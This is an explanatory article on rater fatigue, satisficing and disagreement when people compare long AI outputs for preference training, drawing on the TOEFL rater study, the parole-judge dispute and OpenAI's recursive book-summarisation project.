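# Rater fatigue and unreliable judgments when people compare long AI outputs

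## What raters are asked to do and what length changes

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which alone does not make it follow instructions well. Developers therefore rely on raters, people who judge, write or correct outputs for training or testing an AI system. They usually show a rater two outputs for the same task, called candidates, and ask which is better. Comparisons became popular partly because people find them easy to give, according to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

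The method was developed on short texts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected judgments of summaries of at most 75 tokens, or some 50 to 60 words. A candidate today may be a long research report, a code change that touches dozens of files, or an agent trace, which is the ordered record of an AI agent's reasoning, actions, tool calls and results on one task. Few people doubt that picking the better of two sentences is easier than writing a good one, but judging may not stay easier than doing as the outputs grow. Whether it does affects how developers should use their raters' time.

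### Comparison, demonstration and edit

Suppose the task is to summarise this notice in one sentence: "The library will close at 3 p.m. on Friday for repairs and reopen at 9 a.m. on Monday. It will waive fines on books due on Saturday." A model produces two candidates.

- Candidate A: "The library closes at 3 p.m. on Friday for repairs and reopens at 9 a.m. on Monday."
- Candidate B: "The library shuts all day Friday for repairs and will waive fines on books due on Saturday."

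Output A leaves out the fines, while output B gets the closing time wrong and leaves out the reopening. A rater comparing them weighs these faults and might pick A.

That choice contains no text to imitate, so it trains the model in two steps. The developer first fits a reward model, a separate model that takes a task and one candidate and returns a score predicting what raters would prefer. In the usual formula the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

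P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each output a 50% predicted chance of winning, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring output 73% and a lead of two gives it 88%. Fitting raises the scores of winners and lowers those of losers until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, partly because a reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it was trained on.

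A demonstration is an output that a person writes or performs for the model to imitate. Here the rater ignores both candidates and writes, "The library closes from 3 p.m. Friday to 9 a.m. Monday for repairs and will waive fines on books due Saturday." The developer then adjusts the model to make each word of this sentence more probable after the notice, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

To make an edit, the rater takes candidate B, changes "shuts all day Friday" to "closes at 3 p.m. on Friday" and adds the reopening time. The corrected sentence can serve as a demonstration. It can also be paired with the draft as the preferred version, which yields a comparison without anyone having to choose. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) applies this idea to corrected machine translations. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes both uses of human edits, but for comparisons it pairs good edits with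 unsatisfactory edits.

Developers mix the three. For its image tasks, Meta asked raters to compare two outputs and made correcting the winner optional because of a trade-off between volume and quality, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) presents a dataset in which an expert wrote the winning answer in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs (91%).

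A bare comparison carries at most one bit of information, whether the rater is comparing single sentences or forty-page reports. It doesn't show which paragraph led to the rater's choice, so the reward model isn't trained on that information. A demonstration or an edit of a long document carries much more information because it shows what the text should have been at each point.

### The parts of a rater's work

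Before judging anything, the rater reads the task and its source material, which takes the same time whether there is one candidate or ten. Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed their raters four candidates at once, so that they read the prompt once for all four. With a source of up to 500 tokens and summaries of up to 75, each further candidate added little reading. When a candidate is longer than its source, most of this saving disappears.

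The time raters spend reading grows in proportion to the length of the outputs. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured reading time by blurring the text on screen, so that 300 participants had to move a mouse over the words to reveal them. Each pair of responses averaged 272 words in total, and participants spent roughly 315 to 340 milliseconds per word, or about a minute and a half per pair. At that pace, reading two 5,000-word reports once would take over 50 minutes. Some participants complained that the mouse slowed them down, so ordinary reading would be somewhat quicker.

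Besides reading the candidates, raters have to check them against the source. They would miss Candidate B's mistake about Friday if they didn't look back at the notice. A longer candidate contains more claims, and a longer source takes more searching for each claim, so the work of checking can grow faster than the candidate's length. A rater can skip the checking and still submit a label that looks normal.

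Comparing responses also takes memory, because a rater must remember the first while reading the second. Even with responses of around 140 words, participants in the mouse-tracking study returned to a section they had already left in 54% of trials, and nearly 18% of them went back and forth between the two responses. Rereading is harder with a forty-page report. The study excluded the longest tenth of its source texts, so its data don't cover how people cope at that length.

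The final choice takes one click at any length, but the weighing behind it gets harder. Two short summaries might differ in one respect. Two long reports will differ in dozens, some in favour of each, and the rater has to reduce them all to a single verdict. Writing and editing distribute the same labour differently:

| Part of the work | Comparison | Demonstration | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading task and sources | Once | Once | Once |
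| Reading candidates | Two | None | One draft |
| Verifying claims | In both candidates | In the rater's own text, while writing | In one draft |
| Holding one candidate in memory while reading another | Yes | No | No |
| Deciding | One overall verdict | What to include and how to put it | Fault by fault |
| Producing text | None | All of it | The corrected passages |

Which column comes out cheapest depends on the lengths involved and on how fast the rater can check and write.

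### Agreement and kappa

Long outputs rarely come with an answer key, so researchers usually judge the quality of labels by asking whether raters agree. Raw inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters can match by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, two raters might check 100 summaries for serious errors and each mark 90 as clean. If they agree on 82 clean summaries and 2 faulty ones, their raw agreement is 84%. But two people who each answered "clean" at random 90% of the time would agree on about 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. If the same raters compare 100 pairs, each choosing the left-hand candidate half the time, and agree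 on 84, chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.34 / 0.50, or 0.68.

Published figures show the same effect. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had people code research papers for how they report human evaluation. The coders reached 81% agreement on yes/no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. On multiple-choice questions, where chance agreement is less likely, 69% agreement gave a kappa of 0.52.

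Neither number measures accuracy. If two raters always pick the longer candidate without reading either, kappa is 1. Ziegler and colleagues seem to have run into a milder form of this problem. Their raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The model had become what the researchers call a "smart copier", which took whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences are usually true, and raters can spot copying quickly, so the researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copying instead of judging the summary. A baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source also beat the human summaries, 97% to 3% on Reddit posts and 89% to 11% on news articles.

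The agreement rates fit that suspicion. Raters picked the best of four candidates, so chance agreement was 25%. On the Reddit summaries, two raters agreed 46% of the time, while a rater and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. The reverse held on a simpler task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, where two raters agreed 38% of the time and a rater and a researcher 44%. Independent carelessness could explain the story result, because raters making random mistakes would disagree with each other at least as often as with a careful judge. Higher agreement among raters, as on the summaries, is what a shared habit would produce. This is only a hint, because the gaps are small given margins of two to five points, and the paper's main text lists the 46% as agreement between researchers and raters while its appendix lists it as agreement between raters.

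### Four causes of a poor or inconsistent label

Raters may disagree because they are tired or because they want different things, and low agreement alone doesn't show which. The cause matters because rest helps with fatigue but doesn't resolve differences in preference.

Fatigue is a decline in speed, care or accuracy caused by the work a rater has already done. The clearest evidence of it is that the same item gets a worse label late in a session than early, with the order of items shuffled so that hard ones do not pile up at the end. A falling agreement rate is weaker evidence. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled about 3,500 Setswana tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh,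 and two of the students produced longer and longer runs of the same label. Both changes are consistent with fatigue, and agreement hardly varied with the two available measures of difficulty, a tweet's length and how clearly its language was Setswana. However, agreement was more closely related to how far apart in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. The later batches stretched over weeks of tests and deadlines, so tiredness, a slow drift in standards and a crowded timetable would all produce this pattern. The timestamps also cannot rule out that the students sat together at the start and talked. Repeated items with known answers could have helped to separate these explanations, and evidence from long working sessions comes closer to doing so.

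Some items are difficult in themselves and get misjudged whoever the rater is and whenever they work. The labels improve when raters have more time or know the subject better. The effort was visible in the mouse-tracking study, where pairs of participants who disagreed had read more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 versus 315 milliseconds per word) and had gone back and forth between the responses more often.

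A rater who is satisficing takes a shortcut to an acceptable answer instead of judging fully. Unlike fatigue, this can start with the first item. The labels follow a superficial cue, such as position, length or copied sentences, and change when the cue changes even if the content stays the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend shuffling the order of presentation to test for it. Skipped text suggests satisficing but does not prove it. De Langis and colleagues found that participants skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially the one they rejected, yet those who agreed and those who disagreed had covered almost the same share of the words. Stopping early may be sensible with a bad 130-word answer, but in a long report it may mean missing a decisive error on page 30.

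Honest disagreement remains when careful raters understand the task but want different things. In the library example, someone with a book due on Saturday could reasonably prefer candidate B, because its mistake about Friday does little harm and its information about fines saves a trip. The sign of such disagreement is that each rater gives the same answer when shown the item again, so the difference between them persists.

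Disagreement between raters appears to be common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs, each judged by several raters, and found opposed preferences in 39% and 24% of the pairs. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 and 0.39. Raters most often disagreed because they wanted different amounts of detail. One pair, for example, had a 356-word and a 53-word response to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24% of the disagreements the researchers examined. Reward models trained in the standard way still scored one response clearly higher when raters disagreed, much as they did when raters agreed.

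However, the researchers inferred these causes by reading the pairs, without asking the raters or testing them twice. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the same person scored nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Such scores don't show a stable preference, and it would be odd to call them a value. Repeated ratings also can't show whether raters understand the instructions differently. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean kind can both be perfectly consistent, and only asking them how they read the instructions will reveal the difference. Mei and colleagues found that only around half of the papers they analysed include the guidelines given to raters, so readers often cannot tell what a published disagreement was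 about.

The causes also worsen one another, which the classification in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) allows for, and length increases several at once. Long outputs are harder to judge, the difficulty tempts raters to take shortcuts, and an hour of judging them is tiring.

One direct remedy is to show raters each other's answers. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of labelled online comments, reports that raters initially chose exactly the same answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they reviewed the differences, corrected mistakes and marked answers that were equally right, the figure was at least 72% on every question. Ziegler and colleagues proposed replacing the comparison by asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction. Two people who disagree about whether candidate A or B is better would probably both accept that A omits the fines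 and that B has the wrong closing time.

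## Whether judgments worsen over a working session

Fatigue is the easiest cause of bad labels to treat, since a manager can shorten the session or add a break. How much this would help depends on how much people's judgments worsen after hours of work. Researchers in language testing have measured this effect by checking judgments against known answers. For AI outputs there is little direct evidence, mostly working times and raters' own reports of tiredness.

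### Test raters, survey respondents and parole judges

The TOEFL iBT, an English test for people who want to study abroad, includes speaking tasks that human raters score from recordings. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters under four schedules, which differed in shift length (total scoring time in a day) and session length (time spent scoring without a break). The raters scored about 14,000 responses. The researchers already had a "true" score for 5,446 of these, so they could measure accuracy as well as consistency.

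Accuracy was high overall, but raters on shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, more consistent and more productive than those on longer ones. The most accurate and consistent group worked a six-hour shift in three two-hour sessions. The productivity result suggests that shorter sessions reduce output by less than the lost working time would imply.

This is harder to apply to long AI outputs. A TOEFL speaking response lasts about a minute, so a two-hour session holds dozens of them. Some expert comparisons of professional documents take an hour each, so a rater would make only two in that time. Any tiredness would build up within a single comparison and affect the second output before it affected the second pair. Shuffling the order of the outputs would stop this from favouring one model, but it wouldn't make raters read more carefully.

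Since the early 1990s, survey researchers have used the theory of satisficing to explain what people do when answering carefully becomes too much effort. In this theory, a good answer takes four steps: understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgment and choosing the response that fits. As a questionnaire drags on, respondents may do all four less thoroughly and give the first answer that seems acceptable, which is weak satisficing. In strong satisficing, they skip recall and judgment altogether. They might agree with any statement they are shown, endorse the status quo or give very different things the same rating. The lengthening runs of identical labels in the Setswana tweet study look like this habit of repeating a rating.

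Tired raters are more tempted to take these shortcuts, which can cause more than random error. *Satisficing*, a methods report from the General Social Survey of American attitudes, found signs that these shortcuts can dramatically distort the conclusions researchers draw from correlations. A reward model is vulnerable to the same problem because it learns which features of a text correlate with raters preferring it.

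The best-known claim about tired judges comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Eight judges made the rulings on 50 days over ten months, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). A late-morning snack and a lunch break divided each day into three sessions. Within each session, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero, and it returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers cautiously suggested that repeated decisions wear judges out, and that they then take the easy option of refusing parole.

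That explanation works only if the order of the cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, re-examined the data, added 227 decisions from 12 hearing days and interviewed attorneys and a panel judge. They concluded that the order wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and boards grant them parole less often. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation, but did not report whether it was as steep as before.

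*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) shows that favourable rulings can become less frequent over a session even if the judge doesn't tire and cases come in random order. Favourable rulings took an average of 7.37 minutes, against 5.21 for unfavourable ones. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires or errs, but who ends a session when the next case looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all simulated cases were favourable, only about 13% of the cases the judge still starts at that point would end in parole. The cases that don't fit open the next session and raise the favourable rate there. The favourable rate fell about as steeply in the simulation as in the real rulings.

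Glöckner also thought the original effect was too large for mental depletion to explain. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found a difference of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. He acknowledged that exhaustion may be stronger at work than in a laboratory.

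His main simulation also has a weakness. It assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that the boards didn't know the details in advance. When he removed that foresight, a decline appeared only if he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original researchers had, and let neighbouring rulings resemble each other slightly. Even then, the drop was only about 15%. Later economic research that used arbitrary variation in when prisoners appeared found a similar but weaker pattern. Some of the decline may therefore be real, but a fall from 65% to zero is not a credible measure of how tiredness affects judgment.

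The same artefact could arise in a labelling project. If raters can skip pairs or choose when to stop, many will avoid starting a long comparison ten minutes before the end of a shift. The late pairs will then be short and easy, and accuracy could hold steady or rise as the raters tire.

### Raters of AI outputs

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small check for fatigue, although its main subject is whether automatic judges share human tastes in fiction. Over seven days, seven undergraduates each compared 60 pairs of 400- to 600-word stories. For each pair they made six choices, five on qualities such as authenticity and empathy and one on overall preference. The researchers plotted the time each reader spent on each pair, in the order the reader completed them, and found that pacing stayed stable. In a survey afterwards, four of the seven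 readers reported no fatigue. Of the three who reported fatigue, one said it would have changed their choices and two answered "maybe".

This is mildly reassuring, but the workload was light. The median pair took 5.2 minutes, so 60 pairs come to about five hours, or 45 minutes a day if a reader spread them evenly. The best-performing TOEFL raters worked longer than that in a single day. Stable pacing could also hide the effect of tiredness. The 60 pairs drew on only 20 story premises, so readers met each premise three times, and growing familiarity may have offset any slowing from fatigue.

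The larger limitation is that a preference between two stories has no correct answer, so the researchers could track pace but not accuracy. They couldn't have relied on a fall in agreement to detect worsening judgment either, because two readers chose the same story only 51.9% of the time overall, barely above the 50% expected from coin flips.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that changes in a rater's condition could distort training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but they don't measure an effect. They are mainly concerned with distress. Raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, might come to favour responses that comfort the user immediately and without reservation.

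The paper's mathematics explains why such a shift could matter even if it were small. Suppose that a fraction f of the labels come from raters in the altered state, and that this state changes the probability of choosing a comforting response by δ. The overall probability of choosing it is then:

observed probability = normal probability + f × δ

If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a comforting response that would normally win half its comparisons wins 53% of them. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the 53% estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. A reward model fitted to these labels would score the comforting response about 0.12 points higher. In an idealised version of the reinforcement learning step, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ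 is 0.1, the odds would more than triple. The values of f and δ are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the size of any such effect in real systems remains to be measured.

The formula also applies to ordinary tiredness. If tired raters make random slips, the labels become noisier and a developer can compensate by collecting more of them. A tired rater who starts to favour the longer response is a bigger problem, because the errors consistently favour length and the reward model learns them as a preference.

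The audit the paper proposes would not settle whether labels drift. The paper's most direct prediction is that raters' preference for comforting responses grows with their exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires rater records that companies keep private. Outsiders could instead run a pilot on model outputs, giving 200 prompts to three versions of one open model from successive stages of training and scoring the responses for features such as how early they comfort the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that even a positive result would not show that the raters' state was the cause. They also say that it would count against their hypothesis if labels stayed stable over time once researchers had accounted for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions.

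### What a fast answer means

Response time is easy for labelling software to record, but it is an unreliable measure of accuracy because a rater who answers quickly may have found the choice obvious or may have stopped reading. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, start from evidence that faster answers often reflect stronger preferences. They warn that response times also depend on the rater's usual speed and the complexity of the task, so they compare times only within similar groups, such as the judgments of a single rater. Workload can also affect speed, since reviewers with a long queue of code changes may hurry before they are tired.

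A steady pace is evidence against growing haste, but it doesn't rule out skimming every pair from the start. The fastest reader in the story study took a median of 108 seconds per pair to read two stories of around 450 words each and make six choices. That is about 500 words a minute, more than twice the pace in the mouse-tracking study. The researchers kept this person's answers because the reader was an English major and professional reader whose pace stayed steady. Removing the answers would have moved the results by only 2 to 4 points, about as much as removing those of some much slower readers.

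Kaufmann and colleagues use response times to train a reward model. Within each group of judgments, their method treats the fastest choice as the strongest preference and trains the model to put the widest gap between the scores of those two candidates. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. The response times were also simulated, and the simulation didn't include raters who tire. If a real rater hurries through the last half-hour of a shift, the method would count those hurried choices as that person's strongest preferences. Comparing times within a single rater or session would not prevent this unless the groups also separated early judgments from late ones.

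Richer records of behaviour may not help much either. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, logged the clicks, scrolling and pauses of 32 professional annotators who made 4,200 judgments. They then asked language models to predict each annotator's choices from examples of that person's earlier ones. Adding the logs lowered accuracy from 48.9% to 45.7% for judgments of which response was less harmful, and from 50.1% to 49.2% for judgments of which was more helpful. Adding the annotators' spoken explanations raised it to 50.5% and 53.7%, respectively. The models received the logs as raw lists of events, and the researchers note that summaries, such as how often someone reread a passage, might work better.

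Response time at least limits how much of a long output a rater can have read. A rater who compares two 5,000-word reports in four minutes would have to read 2,500 words a minute to finish both, so they must have skipped most of the text. The verdict may still be sound if the first page of one report shows that it answers the wrong question. A time too short for reading both outputs is therefore a good reason to check the label, but not enough to discard it.

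### A test that would isolate fatigue

The *PERSONAJUDGE* study had several features needed to test whether judgments worsen over a session. He and colleagues gave each conversation to three annotators, shuffled the order within batches of ten and recorded the time of every action. They also let annotators pause after any batch, which could hide the effects of fatigue because those who most needed a rest could take one. They acknowledge that they did not have the same judgments repeated later or use a workload survey to quantify fatigue.

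In a stricter test, researchers would fix the session length in advance, say four hours, and would not let raters skip pairs. They would randomize the order of pairs for each rater, so that each pair comes early for some raters and late for others. They would also give a randomly chosen half of the raters a break before the last hour. The break would help distinguish fatigue from practice and from a slow change in standards, because rest should relieve tiredness but not erase what a rater has learned or restore an old standard.

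Some of the pairs would need known answers. One way to make them is to copy a sound report and add a serious error, such as a wrong figure that reverses the conclusion. A careful rater should prefer the original. Placing the error on page 2 in some copies and on page 30 in others would show whether tired raters miss errors throughout a report or stop reading sooner.

Hidden repeats would cover questions of taste, which have no answer key. A rater would see the same pair twice with the candidates swapped, either both times early in the session or once early and once late. If people contradict themselves more often in the second case, something has changed over the session. Repeats work well for short texts, but a rater will probably recognise a forty-page report. For long candidates, it would be safer to show the repeat on another day or to have different raters judge the same pair at different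 points in the session.

Both short and long pairs must appear throughout the session, because length makes a judgment harder even for a fresh rater. Suppose raters are right on 90% of short pairs and 80% of long ones early in the session. That ten-point gap reflects difficulty or shallow reading. If the figures late in the session are 88% and 70%, the gap has grown to 18 points, and the extra eight points are how much more the earlier work reduced accuracy on long pairs than on short ones. Researchers should measure earlier work in minutes or words, since ten long pairs are much more tiring than ten short ones. They should also keep the final judgments of each session in the analysis, as the parole dispute showed.

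Such a test would take a long time with long documents. To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of catching a real fall, researchers would need roughly 290 known-answer judgments from early in the session and 290 from late, assuming the judgments are independent. If a pair of 5,000-word reports takes 50 minutes to read, that comes to more than 480 hours of reading, not counting time spent checking claims. Detecting a fall of five points would take nearly four times as long. A one-minute recording takes far less time to score, which may be partly why language testers could use thousands of responses with known scores.

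Companies that keep timestamps, rater identities and check questions with known answers could start by using their existing records to test whether accuracy on the check questions falls with time worked, and whether it recovers after scheduled breaks. This analysis would be open to the same objections as the parole study unless the software had assigned the questions at random.

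## Book summaries: timing demonstrations against comparisons

A developer can shorten the task instead of the session. OpenAI tried this with summaries of entire novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had the same trained raters write summaries and compare them, and timed both. They reported how many minutes a demonstration and a comparison took, although their most detailed figures come from passages of about a page.

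### From passages to a whole book

The project used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which could process only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time. The books averaged over 100,000 words, so software split each one into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (450 words), breaking at chapter ends or paragraph gaps where possible. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The software then joined 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into a new text for the model to summarise, and repeated this until one summary of the book remained, usually after three rounds. At each step the model also received as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as would fit, for context.

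Every step involves summarising a text of a page or a few pages, so a rater can do any step without having read the book. Whether writing a summary or comparing two of the model's, the rater works only from the text the model had to summarise at that step. Above the lowest level, that text consists entirely of the model's own summaries.

### What each label cost

For the passages at the lowest level, Wu and colleagues estimated that raters needed 2.5 minutes to read the passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Since raters had to read the passage either way, a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4, or about 40% less.

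Most of the remaining time savings came from reusing that reading. Raters typically saw three summaries of the same passage and compared all three pairs, so the 2.5 minutes of reading come to about 0.8 minutes per comparison.

| Label | Reading | Writing or choosing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2.5 min | 4 min | 6.5 min |
| One comparison per passage | 2.5 min | 1.5 min | 4 min |
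| Three comparisons per passage, each | 0.8 min | 1.5 min | 2.3 min |

The measured average was lower still, at 1.8 minutes per comparison. The researchers suggest this is because three pairs contain only three different summaries, so the rater doesn't have to read six. This overlap also means the third choice often adds nothing, since a rater who prefers A to B and B to C will almost always prefer A to C. There are only six ways to rank three summaries, so a consistent set of three choices carries at most 2.58 bits of information (log₂ 6) instead of three. The choices also depend on a single reading of the passage, so a rater who misunderstood it may get all of them wrong. Three comparisons of one passage are therefore worth somewhat less than three comparisons of different passages.

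For each passage, a demonstration took about as long as a set of three comparisons. The demonstration took 6.5 minutes, while the three comparisons were estimated to take 7 minutes and took about 5.4 at the measured speed. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern at the higher levels, where the texts are longer and both tasks generally took 10 to 15 minutes in total. Comparisons were three times as fast because raters made three in the time one demonstration took.

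Raters could in principle also write several demonstrations after reading a passage once. With three summaries per passage, each summary would take about 4.8 minutes, and comparisons would be only about twice as fast. The researchers briefly tried this by asking for summaries of different lengths, but stopped because the summaries of any one passage were too similar.

Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over an hour more to write the summary, more than 50 times as long as a single step in the tree. In the time they spent on 100,000 labels for parts of books, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books. Because reading takes up most of that time, a rater who skipped the writing would save only about one hour in thirteen.

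### What each label taught the model

A demonstration contains far more information than a comparison, but it isn't necessarily more useful in training. Wu and colleagues tested this on the passage task with a 6-billion-parameter model, much smaller than their largest. They trained three versions of it to imitate about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then used a reward model and reinforcement learning to train the 5,000 and 10,000 versions further, each on about as many comparisons as it had demonstrations.

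| Labels | Rater time at 6.5 and 2.3 minutes | Quality of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours | Baseline |
| 5,000 demonstrations + 5,000 comparisons | 730 hours | About the same |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 hours | Baseline |
| 10,000 demonstrations + 10,000 comparisons | 1,470 hours | Clearly better |

After the first 5,000 demonstrations, adding 5,000 more demonstrations or 5,000 comparisons improved the model about equally, so comparisons, which take less time, already helped more per hour of labeling. After 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons also helped more per label, so the amount of information in a label is evidently a poor guide to its value in training.

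One plausible reason is that imitation has diminishing returns. After 10,000 good summaries, another one adds little that the model hasn't already learned. A comparison is between two of the model's current outputs, so it concerns mistakes the model still makes. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It also didn't include a model trained on comparisons alone, since every comparison run began with a model trained on demonstrations. The results support collecting demonstrations first and switching to comparisons once the model writes passable summaries, and the researchers interpret them the same way.

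It is much less clear that the result carries over to long outputs, because these summaries were under about 100 words each and a rater could read three of them in a minute or two. Length may have caused trouble even at this scale. The reward model worked less well on book passages than a similar one had on Reddit posts in an earlier OpenAI project, and the researchers listed not starting with shorter passages as one of their mistakes.

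Labels from higher in the tree also helped little. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and on the first step that joined their summaries did about as well on whole books as a model trained at every level. The largest model got worse after more training on the full tree. Wu and colleagues could not explain this, but they suggested several possible causes, including noisier comparisons at the higher levels, and could not rule out a bug in their code.

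### Length budgets and agreement

A long summary usually contains more than a short one, which makes the two awkward to compare. If raters reward the extra content, the model learns to write as much as the limit allows. OpenAI therefore told raters to judge how well each summary uses its own length. If summary A has 100 tokens and summary B has 200, the rater decides whether A uses its 100 tokens better than B uses its 200. A short summary that covers the main events can then beat one twice as long that adds only minor scenes.

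Under this instruction, length had no significant effect on how raters judged quality. The instruction may not be the only reason, because no raters worked without it and the project also capped summaries at 128 to 384 tokens, depending on the level. The instruction is also hard to follow, since a rater has to imagine what a good summary of each length would contain. It doesn't establish which length readers would prefer, so the developer has to decide that separately.

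For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two raters read each book, and each wrote a summary of it. They then scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The two raters agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model-written summaries were better. If chance agreement is 50%, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

This is good agreement for a source that takes 12 hours to read, but the conditions favoured agreement. The raters had read the entire book, and writing a summary had already made them decide what was important. The models' summaries also varied widely in quality. One summary of Yaa Gyasi's novel *Transcendent Kingdom* repeatedly described the same quarrel and scored 1.5 out of 7. A rater would need little knowledge of the novel to rank it below a sensible summary. Choosing between two fluent summaries with different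 omissions would be harder.

At the higher levels of the tree, raters agreed less when they found the input summaries less coherent, though the researchers give no figure for the drop. If the input doesn't make clear who betrayed whom, even a rested and careful rater has to guess which candidate summary got it right. Letting raters look up the original passage might have solved this, and the researchers found the idea appealing, but it would have made the raters' task harder, and the models of the time could not take in enough text to work the same way.

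### What splitting loses

Because raters judged each summary only against its immediate input, they could not catch errors carried over from lower-level summaries. If a passage summary has the wrong character dying, the summary above it may repeat the mistake, and a rater who follows the instructions will mark it as accurate. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any individual step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

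Other errors occur because a passage doesn't contain enough of the story. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A rater who had seen only the passage could easily have approved that summary.

Some details become important only later. In a detective novel, a remark in chapter 2 may identify the murderer in chapter 30, but whoever summarises chapter 2 has no reason to keep it. A theme can also build up through hints that are each too small to include. If two characters slowly come to resent each other over twenty chapters, every chapter summary may reasonably leave this out, and then the final summary can't include it either. The omissions could be so large that one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*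 never mentioned his presidency.

Reading more carefully at each step would not recover these details, because someone has to know the whole book, either when choosing what to keep or when judging the result. The tree still makes errors easier to trace, because a person can follow a false statement down through the summaries to the passage where it first appeared. *VeriTrail* (2025) automates this tracing and tests it on rebuilt summary trees for 22 recent books.

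### Judging whole-book summaries since 2021

Models no longer need the tree to summarize a book. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) describes experiments in which models received complete novels in one piece, the longest being *The Count of Monte Cristo* at close to 600,000 tokens. People still read at the same speed, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid paying raters to read whole books. In *BooookScore* (2023), raters judged only whether summaries were coherent, which they could do without reading the book. For *Reading Subtext* (2024), writers judged summaries of their own unpublished short stories.

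Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent books for pleasure. Software broke five model-written summaries of each book into separate claims, 3,158 in total. The raters marked each claim as faithful or not, gave reasons and quoted evidence from the book. Each book took about 11 hours, not counting the original reading, and cost $200.

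That is over two hours for each summary of roughly 450 words, or about five minutes per claim. In the OpenAI project, people who had just read a book needed little more than an hour to write a summary of it. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Kim and colleagues' raters also had to find quotations and may have read the book months earlier. Still, they suggest that checking a summary thoroughly can take longer than writing one, even for someone who knows the book. Part of the reason is that about half of the false claims the researchers classified contradicted no single sentence in the book, so raters had to reason from the story to reject them.

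*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) limited its human checks to the summaries of one book, because paying several people to read more would have been too expensive.

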